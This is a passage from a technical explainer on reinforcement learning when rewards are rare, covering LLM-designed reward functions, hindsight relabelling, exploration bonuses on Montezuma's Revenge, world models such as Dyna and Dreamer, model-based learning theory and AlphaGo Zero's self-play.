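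One of the most damaging mistakes was what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding. One function for DoorKey-8×8 gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps were worth as much as a reward of 1 for finishing. The learner walked in circles, much as the boat had done in its lagoon, and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. Other functions contained errors about the environment, such as mixed-up action codes, and a few gave bonuses too small to matter.

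When the model saw only the numerical results and a request to improve, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of warnings about common mistakes, without any diagnosis of the current function, brought success back up to 87.6% and 70.7%. In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues also gave the version without revision this list and a full description of the environment. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences between the versions with and without revision remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the benefit may therefore come from telling the model in advance what tends to go wrong. The functions also had access to the learner's position and what it was carrying, which a robot with only a camera would have to infer.

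The same idea applies when the learner is a language model. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026), the model Kimi K2 wrote 50 extra rewards for training a small Llama model on school mathematics problems. Every training run also used three fixed rewards for format and correctness. A perfectly formatted wrong answer could score 3.5 on these three, compared with 8 for a perfectly formatted right answer.

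The search ran in five rounds, and Kimi K2 received a ranking of the earlier rewards before writing new ones. The best combination raised the trained model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.609 to 0.795. Five rewards drawn at random from the pool lowered the score to 0.047, so adding feedback can be much worse than adding none. Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the rewards on the same test questions they used to report the result, so the gain would probably be smaller on new questions.

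### Learning from where a failed attempt ended

Hindsight relabelling, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017 as hindsight experience replay, trains a policy that takes a goal as an input. When an attempt misses its goal, the method treats the state it reached as the goal and trains the policy on that, so no one has to judge which states are promising.

Suppose a robot arm has to push a puck to a point 30 cm to the right and 40 cm forward, but pushes it only 10 cm to the right and 5 cm forward and gets no reward. The algorithm stores this attempt unchanged. It also stores a copy in which the goal is the point where the puck stopped, so the last push earns a reward of 1. If the learner's estimates start at zero and its step size is 0.1, the estimate for that push rises to 0.1 for the new goal and stays at 0 for the original one.

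On its own, this wouldn't help the arm reach the original goal. If the estimates were stored in a table with a separate entry for each goal, learning to reach the first point would teach the arm nothing about reaching the second. But when a neural network raises its estimates for one goal, it usually raises them for nearby goals too. The arm learns to push the puck to points in a small region. When it aims for points near the edge of that region, the puck ends up in new places, and the region grows until it includes the original goal.

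The extra information comes from the environment, since each attempt shows what its actions achieved. The designer still has to supply a way to describe goals and a test for whether a state meets one. The learning algorithm must also be able to learn from actions that the policy chose while pursuing a different goal, as Q-learning can.

Relabelling helps little if failed attempts all end in the same way. If a robot arm never touches the puck, every relabelled attempt has the goal of leaving the puck where it is, which any movement that misses the puck achieves. Relabelling also works better when the goal is to reach a particular state than when it is to win. A lost chess game can be relabelled as a success at reaching its final position, but practising how to reach lost positions is a poor way to learn to win.

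### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game, became the standard test for exploration. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a rope, avoid a rolling skull and pick up a key, and a mistake along the way usually means losing a life. DeepMind's 2015 deep Q-learning system matched human players on many Atari games but scored zero on this one. The human player in the comparison averaged about 4,400 points.

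In 2018, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen of OpenAI trained a system to play Montezuma's Revenge using one recording of a person playing. They started the system near the end of the recording, where a short sequence of actions was enough to match the person's remaining score. Once it managed this often enough, they moved the starting point back a little, and they repeated this until it could play from the beginning. The system had to discover only a short new stretch at each stage, and it wasn't trained to copy the person's moves. It scored 74,500 points, but the method needs a successful recording and a simulator that can restore any moment of it.

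Random network distillation (RND), which Yuri Burda and colleagues published later in 2018, used neither. It gives the learner a bonus for unfamiliar screens. RND measures familiarity by training a second network to predict the output of a fixed network with random weights. The prediction error is larger for screens unlike those the second network has trained on, so it can serve as the bonus. The learner averaged about 8,000 points, above the human average.

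A learner that relies on this kind of bonus can abandon promising areas before it has fully explored them. Suppose it finds two promising corridors and, while exploring the first, uses up the bonus near the entrance to the second. It then has no incentive to return to the second corridor, even though it has never seen the far end. Researchers call this detachment, and Zhang and colleagues list it among the known weaknesses of exploration bonuses, along with networks' tendency to forget what they learned earlier.

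Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues designed Go-Explore to avoid detachment. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to one, and explores from there with random actions. When it finds a new situation, or a better route to an old one, it updates the archive. In the original version, it returned by restoring a saved game state. A second stage then trained a policy to cope with small random disturbances, using the best routes as demonstrations in the same way as Salimans and Chen.

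An early version from 2019 averaged more than 43,000 points when it recognised situations only by a shrunken image of the screen. With game-specific information, such as the character's position, the room and the number of keys, it averaged more than 650,000. The version published in *Nature* in 2021 could also use a trained policy to return to earlier situations, which removed the need to restore saved states.

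These scores aren't a fair ranking of the algorithms, because each had different help. Salimans and Chen used a human recording and resets, RND used only its bonus, and the highest Go-Explore average depended on both resets and knowledge of the game. Zhang and colleagues similarly wrote in 2021 that impressive results in the field often relied on hand-designed dense rewards, exploration strategies with a lot of domain knowledge, or an environment whose rules the system already knew.

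### When the bonus competes with the goal

An exploration bonus is also a reward, so the learner may pursue it at the expense of the task. Results can be very sensitive to how much weight the designer gives the bonus. In the MiniGrid tests of Wang and colleagues, RND solved DoorKey-5×5 every time with a weight of 0.01, but only 15% of the time with 0.1. On DoorKey-8×8, none of the three weights they tried reached a 1% success rate. The bonus also changes as the learner explores, so the targets for its value estimates keep changing too.

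Cho and Tran's method, intrinsic reward policy optimization, keeps the exploration bonus separate from the task reward. It makes several copies of a base policy and gives each its own bonus. It then updates each copy five times to earn more of that bonus, which can change the copy's behavior enough for it to find the task reward. Finally, the method calculates how a small change to the base policy would have changed the task reward each copy found, and updates the base policy accordingly, giving more weight to copies that found more task reward.

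This gives the base policy a useful update direction when its own gradient is close to zero. The direction is biased because it improves the policy that the base becomes after five exploratory updates, not the base policy itself. The final policy is therefore the best of these updated copies.

Cho and Tran tested the method on nine tasks, mostly mazes. It had the best final performance on seven and tied with one or two other methods on the remaining two. A variant of RND hardly improved on plain PPO in the three discrete mazes, and it failed completely at moving a robot arm to a target.

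The bonuses, derived from an analysis of how states connect, rewarded the copies for spreading out through the environment. Bonuses from a random network worked less well in one maze and about equally well in another. The method extends the learner's range, but if none of the copies reaches the task reward, the base policy still gets no useful signal.

### One goal and no rewards

A much simpler method seems to need almost none of this help. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one observation of the goal state, such as a lid on a box. The arm tried to reach that state in every training episode, without rewards, demonstrations or easier goals.

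Liu and colleagues ran a random policy for 600,000 episodes on each of three tasks with the arm, and it never succeeded. With their method, the arm first put the lid on the box after 3,197 attempts on average, moved a block to another bin after 9,329, and inserted a peg into a hole after 15,895. The method also solved a spiral maze. Long before its first success, the robot had learned to move its hand, then to push objects, and then to pick them up.

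It did better than learners with a dense reward and learners that practised on a range of goals chosen by people. A method that combined a sparse reward with hindsight relabelling rarely reached the goal. These comparisons cover only four tasks with five runs each, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that a learner needs human guidance on the way to the goal.

So where does the guidance come from? The learner trains a network, called the critic, to judge which states are likely to follow from an action. The critic turns a state and action into one list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and a possible future state $s_f$ into another, $\psi(s_f)$. Training raises the product of the two lists for states that did come later in the same episode, and lowers it for states drawn from elsewhere in the data. In theory, the result is

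$$\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s_f) = \log p(s_f\,|\,s,a) - \log p(s_f)$$

The critic's score measures how much more likely a future state becomes after an action. The policy chooses actions with a high score for the goal. Every episode provides training data for the critic, whether or not the robot succeeds, so the learner gets information from more than the rare reward.

That doesn't explain why the robot explores, because before the first success the critic has no data about how to reach the goal. Liu and colleagues said they lacked a clear explanation. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues later proposed one in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025). They proved that, under an assumption about how well the critic has trained, the policy in effect maximises an internal reward, the similarity $\psi(s)^\top\psi(g)$ between the states $s$ it visits and the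 goal $g$.

At the start of training, the network represents all states in nearly the same way, so they all resemble the goal. As the critic learns to tell visited states apart, it removes what their representations have in common, including what they share with the goal. Visited states therefore become less similar to the goal, which makes unvisited states more attractive by comparison. Once the robot reaches the goal, the states along its route become more similar to the goal, and the robot starts to repeat the route. Bastankhah and colleagues compare this to R-MAX, which is also optimistic about anything it hasn't tried.

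They tested the explanation by changing the representations. When they made the critic's representation of one patch of a maze resemble that of the goal, the learner often made a detour through the patch, even on its way to the real goal. When they gave a room a representation opposite to the goal's, the learner avoided it. They also replaced the lists of numbers with a table that stored a separate similarity for every pair of states. The table version needed about 100 times as many samples, which suggests that much of the method's sample efficiency comes from the compressed representation. Liu and colleagues had similarly found that exploration became ineffective when they replaced the product of two lists with a single network.

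The result therefore refutes the claim that sparse tasks need shaping or demonstrations, but the method still relies on structure. The designer supplies the goal in the same format as the learner's observations, and an objective that lets the learner extract information from every failure. The method also depends on the environment, because ruling out one unsuccessful path is useful only if the lesson carries over to similar states. It wouldn't in the worst-case tree, where every branch is unrelated to the rest. The method doesn't guarantee wide exploration either. When Liu and colleagues set a goal that was impossible to reach in a maze, the learner got stuck and left many states unvisited. All the tests involve reaching a particular state, but many tasks, such as winning a game or finding a proof, have no single end state that a designer could show in advance.

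Different training runs also found different solutions to the block task. One learned to push the block against the wall of its bin and flick it across, another learned to lift it and drop it gently, and a third chose between the two depending on where the block started. The goal specified only where the block had to end up, and the critic helped the robot get it there without fixing the method.

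Like a world model, the critic predicts what follows from an action. But it predicts only which states are likely to come later and can't generate the steps in between, so the robot can't use it to simulate an attempt before making one.

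## How does a learned world model help when reward is rare?

A world model can generate the steps between an action and its eventual result, which the critic can't. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write it as a network with parameters $\theta$ that approximates

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Given the current state and an action, the network predicts the next state, the next observation $o_{t+1}$ (such as a camera image), and the reward.

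Suppose the robot looking for its charging dock takes three correct turns and then a wrong one. Its return is zero, so REINFORCE learns nothing from the attempt. A world model gets four training examples from it, one for each turn, labeled with where the robot saw that turn lead. Learning the model is therefore a supervised problem, unlike learning to reach the dock.

The model becomes useful for choosing actions once the learner has reached the reward or someone has specified where it is. The learner can then use the model to work out which states lead to the reward, which states lead to those, and so on back to the start, without making another real attempt.

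### Counting steps in a corridor

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) traces this way of learning to Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. A Dyna learner takes a real step, updates its estimates as in Q-learning, and records the resulting state and reward in its model. Between real steps, it picks a recorded state and action, looks up the result the model predicts, and makes the same Q-learning update it would make after a real step.

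A robot starts in the first cell of a ten-cell corridor, with a dock just past the tenth. It can step forward or back, but stepping back from the first cell leaves it in place. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All estimates start at zero, and later rewards count for slightly less. The robot takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. Nothing in the corridor is random, so the robot can use a learning rate of 1.

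Every estimate starts at zero, so the robot moves at random. Getting from cell $i$ to the next one for the first time takes $2i$ steps on average, which adds up to 110 steps to reach the dock. As in the maze, Q-learning then extends the learned values back by one cell per episode, so the robot needs ten episodes to learn the whole route. In each episode, it moves at random until it reaches a cell whose value it has already learned.

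A Dyna robot also needs 110 steps to reach the dock, but suppose it then stops to practise with its model. The model holds at most 20 entries, one for each of two actions in ten cells. The first useful simulated step is from the ninth cell to the tenth, the next is from the eighth to the ninth, and so on back to the first cell. If the robot picks entries at random, it takes about 20 simulated steps to pick each of these nine, or about 180 in total.

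| | Real steps to the first reward | Further real steps until the robot always goes forward | Simulated steps after the first reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 110 | 375 | 0 |
| Dyna | 110 | 0 | about 180 |

If the robot practises in order, working backwards from the dock, nine simulated steps are enough. But simulated practice before the first reward has no effect, because every reward in the model is zero and every update replaces a zero with a zero. The model therefore speeds up learning after the first success but doesn't make that success come sooner.

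In a corridor this simple, a learner that stored its real steps and replayed them would do as well as Dyna, because Dyna's model contains only those steps. A neural network model can add information by predicting the results of actions that the learner has tried only in similar states. If someone moves the dock to the third cell and tells the Dyna robot, the robot can correct a few entries in its model and plan a new route, whereas its old Q-learning estimates are all based on the old dock's location.

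### How Dreamer trains on imagined episodes

A table can't hold an entry for every possible camera image, so Dreamer applies the same idea with neural networks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, which trains a world model, a critic that estimates returns, and an actor (the policy).

At each real step, an encoder compresses the image $x_t$ into a short list of codes $z_t$. Because one image doesn't show what is behind the camera, another network keeps a running memory $h_t$ of what has happened so far. A third predicts the codes from the memory alone, before the image arrives:

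$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

Training brings the prediction $\hat{z}_t$ and the actual codes $z_t$ closer together. With this objective alone, the encoder could give every image the same codes, which would make the predictions correct but useless. Dreamer therefore also trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from $h_t$ and $z_t$, which forces the codes to keep information about the image. Two other outputs predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

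Reconstructing images gives the model far more to learn from than the reward does. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers to predict at every step, even in attempts that earn no reward.

To improve the policy, Dreamer takes a state from its stored experience and simulates what follows with its world model. The actor chooses an action, the model predicts the next codes, the reward and whether the episode continues, and the actor chooses again. This repeats for 15 steps, using only codes and memory, without images. The critic estimates the return beyond the last step.

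Dreamer combines the predicted rewards and the critic's estimates into a target for each imagined step, working backwards from the end:

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\left[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\right], \qquad R^\lambda_T = v_T$$

In this formula $r_t$ is the predicted reward for the action taken at step $t$, $c_t$ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, and $v_{t+1}$ is the critic's estimate for the state that follows. (Hafner and colleagues index that estimate as $v_t$.) They set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.997 and $\lambda$ to 0.95. A higher $\lambda$ makes the target depend more on the imagined rewards and less on the critic's estimates.

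Suppose the tenth action of an imagined episode earns a reward of 1, and the critic's estimates are still zero everywhere. The target for the first step is $(0.997 \times 0.95)^9$, or about 0.61. Once the critic has learned the values of the states in between, the target rises to $0.997^9$, or about 0.97. A reward 100 steps away takes longer to have an effect, because each imagined episode covers only 15 steps. The critic first learns the values of states within 15 steps of the reward, and those values are then used at the ends of imagined episodes that start earlier. As in Dyna, value estimates spread backwards from the reward, but here they can spread up to 15 steps at a time.

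The critic learns to predict these targets. The actor learns by a version of REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely if its target is above the critic's estimate for the state and less likely if the target is below it. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor from settling on one action too early. In the real environment, Dreamer takes its actions directly from the actor, without planning ahead.

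Practice in imagined episodes uses computation instead of real experience. On Atari games, Hafner and colleagues train on each real step 32 times. If each use starts one imagined episode of 15 steps, the policy gets 480 imagined steps for every real one. On robot control tasks, where they allow much less real experience, they train on each real step 512 times, which gives 7,680 imagined steps by the same calculation.

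### Does the model's training signal matter?

Hafner and colleagues tested which training signals Dreamer's performance depends on, using 14 varied tasks. In one variant, errors in predicting rewards and values no longer shaped the internal representation (the codes and the memory). The networks that predict rewards and values still learned, but they had to use a representation trained only on other signals. In the other variant, image reconstruction no longer shaped the representation.

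Removing Dreamer's reconstruction signal hurt performance much more than removing its reward and value signals, which helped only on some tasks. Most earlier deep reinforcement learning systems relied mainly on reward and value signals, which hardly vary until the learner finds a reward. Because Dreamer relies mainly on reconstruction, it can build most of its representation from failed attempts.

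This experiment supports the claim that learning from unrewarded steps is valuable, but it tests only the representation. Both variants still practised in imagination, so the result doesn't show how much that practice contributes. Hafner and colleagues also didn't choose the tasks based on how rare their rewards were.

A control task called Cartpole Swingup Sparse allows a more direct comparison. A moving cart has to swing a pole upright and earns nothing until the pole is nearly vertical. With camera images and a million steps, Dreamer scored 759 out of a possible 1,000 and PPO scored 1, but DrQ-v2, which has no world model, scored 773. When the learners received positions and speeds instead of images and had half a million steps, Dreamer scored 491 and D4PG, which also has no world model, scored 752. Unlike PPO, DrQ-v2 and D4PG store their experience and train on it repeatedly, so on this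 task reusing experience seems to matter more than modelling the environment.

### When a model needs exponentially fewer episodes

A world model makes a larger difference in some tasks than in others, and Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, prove that the difference can be exponential. For this they need a definition of a model-free learner that covers every such algorithm, including ones nobody has invented. Theirs concerns what the algorithm can observe. It starts from a set $\mathcal{G}$ of candidate functions, each of which scores the actions available in a state $x$. A model-free learner never observes $x$ itself, only the list of scores:

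$$\Phi_{\mathcal{G}}(x) = \left[g(x,a)\right]_{g \in \mathcal{G},\, a \in \mathcal{A}}$$

The candidates can be value functions or policies, so the definition covers both Q-learning and policy-gradient methods.

The theorem concerns a family of at most $2^H$ tasks with horizon $H$, which share a reward function and whose return never exceeds 1. A model-based learner that knows the family, but not which task it faces, comes within $\epsilon$ of the best return after a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with $H$ and $1/\epsilon$. The model-free learner is given the best value function and the best policy for every task as candidates. Even so, if its number of episodes grows more slowly than $2^H$, then on some task it has at least a one-in-three chance of ending more than 1/2 below the best return. $2^H$ is about a million for a horizon of 20 and about a trillion for a horizon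 of 40.

The tasks in the proof have many possible states but simple rules. Each state consists of $H$ variables with four possible values, and each variable's next value depends only on the action, the time and the current value of one variable. With two actions and a horizon of 20, a table of such rules needs 12,800 entries. If every variable could depend on all the others, the table would need about 3.5 × 10¹⁵. A learner that observes the variables can learn these rules quickly. Different states can have the same scores, so a learner that observes only the scores may not be able to tell what its actions changed.

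Sun and colleagues attach several conditions to this result. The model-based learner must start with a set of models that includes the true one, which can be a much stronger requirement than starting with a set of value functions that includes the best one. The lower bound also no longer holds if the set of candidate functions is rich enough for its scores to reveal the state. In small tasks where the learner can keep a table, the scores of all possible value functions identify the state, so the definition of model-free learning does not restrict the learner. Sun and colleagues cite work showing almost no gap in sample efficiency between model-based and model-free learning in such tasks.

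The theorem also covers only the number of episodes a learner needs, not the amount of computation. Finding the best plan in a task made of separate variables is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. A learner could therefore have a perfect model of a task and still be unable to find the best plan.

*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives another reason a model may be easier to learn than a value function. In one example, the state is a row of $n$ switches, each action flips two of them, and the only reward comes when all are off. Predicting the next state is easy because only two switches change. But the reward is reachable only if an even number of switches are on, so computing a state's value requires checking the whole row. The paper proves that circuits with a fixed number of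 layers need exponentially many components to compute this value, while small circuits of the same kind can compute the rules and the reward.

Parity is hard only because the number of layers is limited. A circuit whose depth grows with the number of switches computes it easily, so the example doesn't show that large networks can't represent value functions. Zhu and colleagues also fitted small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to the movements, reward and value function of five simulated robots. For every robot, the approximation error was much larger for the value function than for the movements or the reward. However, they had to use an estimate of the value function learned by another algorithm, which may have contained errors.

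### The first reward still has to come from exploration

Dreamer performs poorly on Deep Sea, a task designed to isolate exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid and drops one row at each step, moving left or right as it falls. The reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent reaches it only by moving right at every step, and each move right carries a small penalty. Deep Sea is part of BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tests. Dreamer had the highest average BSuite score of the algorithms Hafner and colleagues compared, but it scored 0.00 on Deep Sea. Bootstrapped DQN, a model-free method, scored 1.00. It trains several value networks and follows one of them for a whole episode, so it can act on an untried value estimate for long enough to show whether it is right.

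Dreamer fails because of how it is trained. Until the learner finds the reward, its experience contains only zeros and small penalties, so the reward predictor learns to predict only those, and imagined episodes can't include the reward. Hafner and colleagues also start the reward predictor and critic at zero, because random initial predictions of large rewards delayed learning. With no predicted reward, the actor explores only because of the bonus for randomness, and random moves almost never form an unbroken series to the right.

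Dreamer's results on Atari games with rare rewards are mixed. After 200 million frames, it averaged 1,852 points on Montezuma's Revenge, less than PPO's 2,368, and scored 0 on Pitfall. On Private Eye it scored 26,432, while PPO scored 73.

An agent can also explore to learn the environment before anyone specifies a reward. Chi Jin and colleagues analysed this approach in 2020 under the name reward-free exploration. As Timor and colleagues summarise it, the learner first collects data without any reward and later plans for a particular one, and the guarantee on how much data it needs holds for every possible reward function at once.

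The record-keeping learner on the combination lock, for example, can fill its table whether or not the lock contains a reward. Someone could then attach a reward to any entry, and the learner could plan the best route without another episode. But the learner has to explore everything, because nothing indicates in advance which parts will matter. In a large environment, most of that exploration may cover places that no later task requires.

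With camera images, the learner needs another way to recognise what it hasn't yet learned. Plan2Explore, which Ramanan Sekar, Oleh Rybkin and colleagues published in 2020, trains several networks to predict the next state from the same state and action. The networks start from different random weights, so their predictions differ until they have trained on enough similar examples. The method trains a policy in imagination, as Dreamer does, to reach states where the predictions differ widely, using the size of the difference as the reward.

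Random network distillation, the bonus from the Montezuma's Revenge experiments, scores a screen only after the learner has reached it. Plan2Explore can predict that a door five steps away leads somewhere uncertain, and can train its policy on the route inside the model before the learner takes it. Disagreement between the networks' predictions is also a better guide than prediction error when part of the environment is random. Television static never becomes predictable, so a bonus for prediction error would keep attracting the learner to it. Networks trained on enough static converge on the same average prediction, so the disagreement bonus disappears.

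When someone later specifies a task, the learner can train a new policy inside the model it built while exploring. The exploration bonus and the task reward then apply at different times, so they do not conflict. In the worst-case tree, however, the bonus would give no guidance, because the networks would disagree equally about every untried branch.

### Errors that grow and errors that attract

Zidan and colleagues list compounding prediction errors among the persistent problems of world models. Each imagined step starts from the result of the one before, so a mistake carries forward. If every prediction has a 99% chance of being right, a sequence of 15 has an 86% chance of being entirely right, but a sequence of 500 has less than a 1% chance. Many methods therefore keep imagined episodes short and start them from real states. Dreamer does both, and uses its critic to estimate the rewards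 beyond the fifteenth step.

How much can a model's errors distort the return that it predicts for a policy? Timor and colleagues derive an upper limit for deterministic tasks:

$$\left|J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\right)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

$J$ is the real return and $\hat{J}$ is the return in the model. The model's largest error in predicting a reward is $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$, and its largest error in predicting a next state is $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. The three $L$ terms measure sensitivity. If two states differ slightly, their successors under the same action differ by at most $L_f$ times as much. $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ are the corresponding limits for the reward and the policy's choice of action.

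With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 can change the return by up to 1. The effect of an equally small error in the predicted next state depends heavily on how sensitive the dynamics are. With $L_r = 1$ and $L_\pi = 0.1$, it changes the return by at most about 2.4 if $L_f = 0.5$, but by up to about 55 if $L_f = 0.9$. The bound no longer applies when $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ reaches 1, as it does in any environment where small differences grow from step to step.

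In practice the error is usually much smaller than this limit. Timor and colleagues checked the limit on 525 simulated configurations, and it held in all of them. In the median case the limit was about 65 times the actual error, though in a few cases the two were almost equal.

The formula applies to a fixed policy, but training searches for the policy with the highest predicted return, so it tends to select policies that the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are all worth nothing, and the model's estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 0.25. Training can try far more than 100 plans, including some that lead to situations where the model is badly wrong because the learner has little data about them.

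More practice inside the same model doesn't correct such errors. A learned reward predictor that wrongly assigns a reward to some state does so in every imagined episode that reaches it. Timor and colleagues show that if reward noise is random and averages zero, REINFORCE still gets the right update on average, and extra episodes reduce the added variability. A systematic error in the reward, however, biases the update, and averaging over more episodes doesn't remove that bias.

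If the model wrongly predicts a reward behind a wall, the agent goes there, finds nothing, and adds the failure to its data, which can correct the model. Mistakes in the other direction are harder to notice. If the model wrongly predicts that the corridor to the dock is blocked, the agent avoids the corridor and never collects the data that would correct the prediction. When reward is rare, that corridor may be the only route to it, so optimism about untried actions, as in R-MAX, remains useful even for a learner with a good model.

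### What the model needs in its data

A learner that trains on a fixed set of recordings can't correct its model by acting in the real environment. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, tested this situation on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of recorded play for each. Policies trained entirely inside the resulting models reached a median of 77% of the way from random play to an expert system's performance, and did better than the expert in three games.

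The recordings came from that expert, which had learned from hundreds of millions of steps in the real games. Kim explains that random play would never have reached the later stages of games such as Hero and Frostbite, so the model couldn't have learned them. But a model trained only on the expert's play tends to collapse as soon as a policy strays from the expert's path, so Kim mixed in random actions, starting with purely random play and ending with almost none. On average, about 9% of the actions were random.

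The experiment shows that a model can replace a lot of trial and error when its data already cover the parts of the game that matter. In these games, another learner had already done the exploring. Inaccurate reward predictions also seemed to limit the results, since policies tended to do better in games where the separate reward network was more accurate.

A larger network didn't always make a better model. Kim trained a separate model for each game and varied the size from about 6 million to 300 million parameters. Larger models predicted better in 12 games. In six others, they fitted their training data almost perfectly but predicted new data less well. Size made little difference in another six, and in the remaining two, performance fell and then improved as size increased.

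This problem disappeared when Kim trained one model on all 26 games. Once that model was large enough to fit its training data, making it larger never worsened its predictions in any game. But a model of the same size trained on a single game still predicted that game better.

### Reading the rules instead of learning them

Some environments are run by a program whose source code specifies their rules exactly. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave this source code to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the model GPT-6 Astra. Codex read the code, then wrote, tested and revised a program that chose the actions, without training a policy network by reinforcement learning.

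The agent needed 1,789 environment steps to reach an 80% success rate on DoorKey-8×8, the key-and-door task on which PPO rarely succeeded without shaping. DreamerV3 needed 400,000, and a deep Q-learning system had not reached that rate after 10 million. Zhang and colleagues also removed the intermediate rewards from four StarCraft battle maps. The reinforcement learning baseline then won no games, though it had won about 95% on one map with those rewards. The coding agent won every game on three of the maps and 56% on the fourth.

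The agent mostly succeeded even without the source code, where it could have read the reward rule instead of searching for the reward. Given only a description of the task and its interface, it succeeded every time on DoorKey and the three other grid worlds. Across all 16 tasks in the comparison, access to the code raised the average score in eight, lowered it in three and made no difference in five. Much of the advantage over reinforcement learning must therefore come from what the language model already knew. These are public benchmarks, so its training data may well have included their code or discussions of how to solve them.

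The source code mattered more in a task where a robot arm had to complete four jobs in a kitchen and the agent had only recordings to work from. On a set of recordings in which few attempts completed all four jobs, programs written without the source code finished all four in 3% of episodes, compared with 92% for programs written with it. The recorded rewards showed that the arm had completed something, but not which object had earned the reward. By reading the rules for completing each job, the agent could match actions to objects, which solved this credit assignment problem.

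Knowing the rules helped less with fine motor control. Dreamer outscored the coding agent on both versions of a task in which a two-legged robot has to walk, and on recordings of simulated running and hopping, the agent did worse on average than most of the learning methods. Most real environments also have no source code to read. The WorldCoder system instead has a language model write the program from its own experience, then plans with it. This again requires collecting the right experience, but a person can read the resulting model and check it for mistakes.

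## What did the best-known successes with sparse reward rely on?

The standard example of learning from a single final reward is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017. It learned the board game Go without any human games, and its only reward was 1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game. A game takes around 200 moves, with up to 361 places to put each stone. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

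Like the coding agent that read its environment's source code, AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules. It also had a search procedure that used those rules and an opponent that was always about as good as itself.

### How search turns one result into a target at every move

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position $s$ and produces a probability $p$ for each move and an estimate $v$, between −1 and 1, of the final result. Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses the rules to explore possible continuations. It runs 1,600 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

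$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$N(s,a)$ counts the earlier simulations that tried move $a$ in position $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions where those simulations ended. $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, and $c$ is a constant. The search therefore favours moves that have led to good positions, but also tries rarely tried moves that the network gives a high probability. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates its value, and this estimate is included in $Q$ for every move that led there.

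AlphaGo Zero picks its move according to how many simulations went to each one, and stores these shares as a target $\pi$. After the game, it trains the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

along with a small penalty on large weights. Here $z$ is the result of the game for the player whose turn it was.

Suppose the network gives an early move a probability of 5%, but 960 of the 1,600 simulations go to it because it leads to good positions. The target for that move is then 60%. It stays at 60% even if the player loses the game through a mistake a hundred moves later, whereas REINFORCE would make this move less likely, along with all the loser's other moves. A 200-move game provides 200 of these targets, each covering every legal move, as well as 200 positions labelled with the final result.

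Search uses computation to work out what the rules and the current value estimates imply, but it adds no new information about who won. With an untrained network, it helps only near the end of a game, where simulations can reach a final position and the rules determine the result. The network then learns to judge late positions, which makes search useful a little earlier in the game, and so on back to the opening. Values spread backwards as they do in Q-learning, but search can carry them across several moves at once.

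DeepMind measured the effect of search during play on a larger version that had trained for 40 days. Its Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess and Go, was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move. At that gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. Jessica Hamrick and colleagues (2021) also studied the role of search in training by removing planning from different parts of MuZero, a later system in the same family. They found that planning helped most during learning, by improving both the training targets and the training data.

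DeepNash, another DeepMind system, reached expert level at Stratego in 2022 by learning from the results of games against itself, without any search.

### An opponent of the right strength

Even the first game of Go between two untrained copies of a network produces a winner, because White gets 7.5 extra points to make up for moving second, which rules out draws. By contrast, a beginner that played only against a champion would lose every game and learn nothing from the results.

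Self-play keeps the success rate near 50%, where a pass-or-fail result carries the most information. The opponent improves along with the learner, so the learner gets a curriculum (a sequence of gradually harder tasks) that nobody has to design. Even so, at one bit per result, all the rewards AlphaGo Zero received in its 4.9 million games would fit in about 600 kilobytes. It ran roughly 1.6 trillion simulations during those games, so most of what it learned must have come from working out the consequences of the rules.

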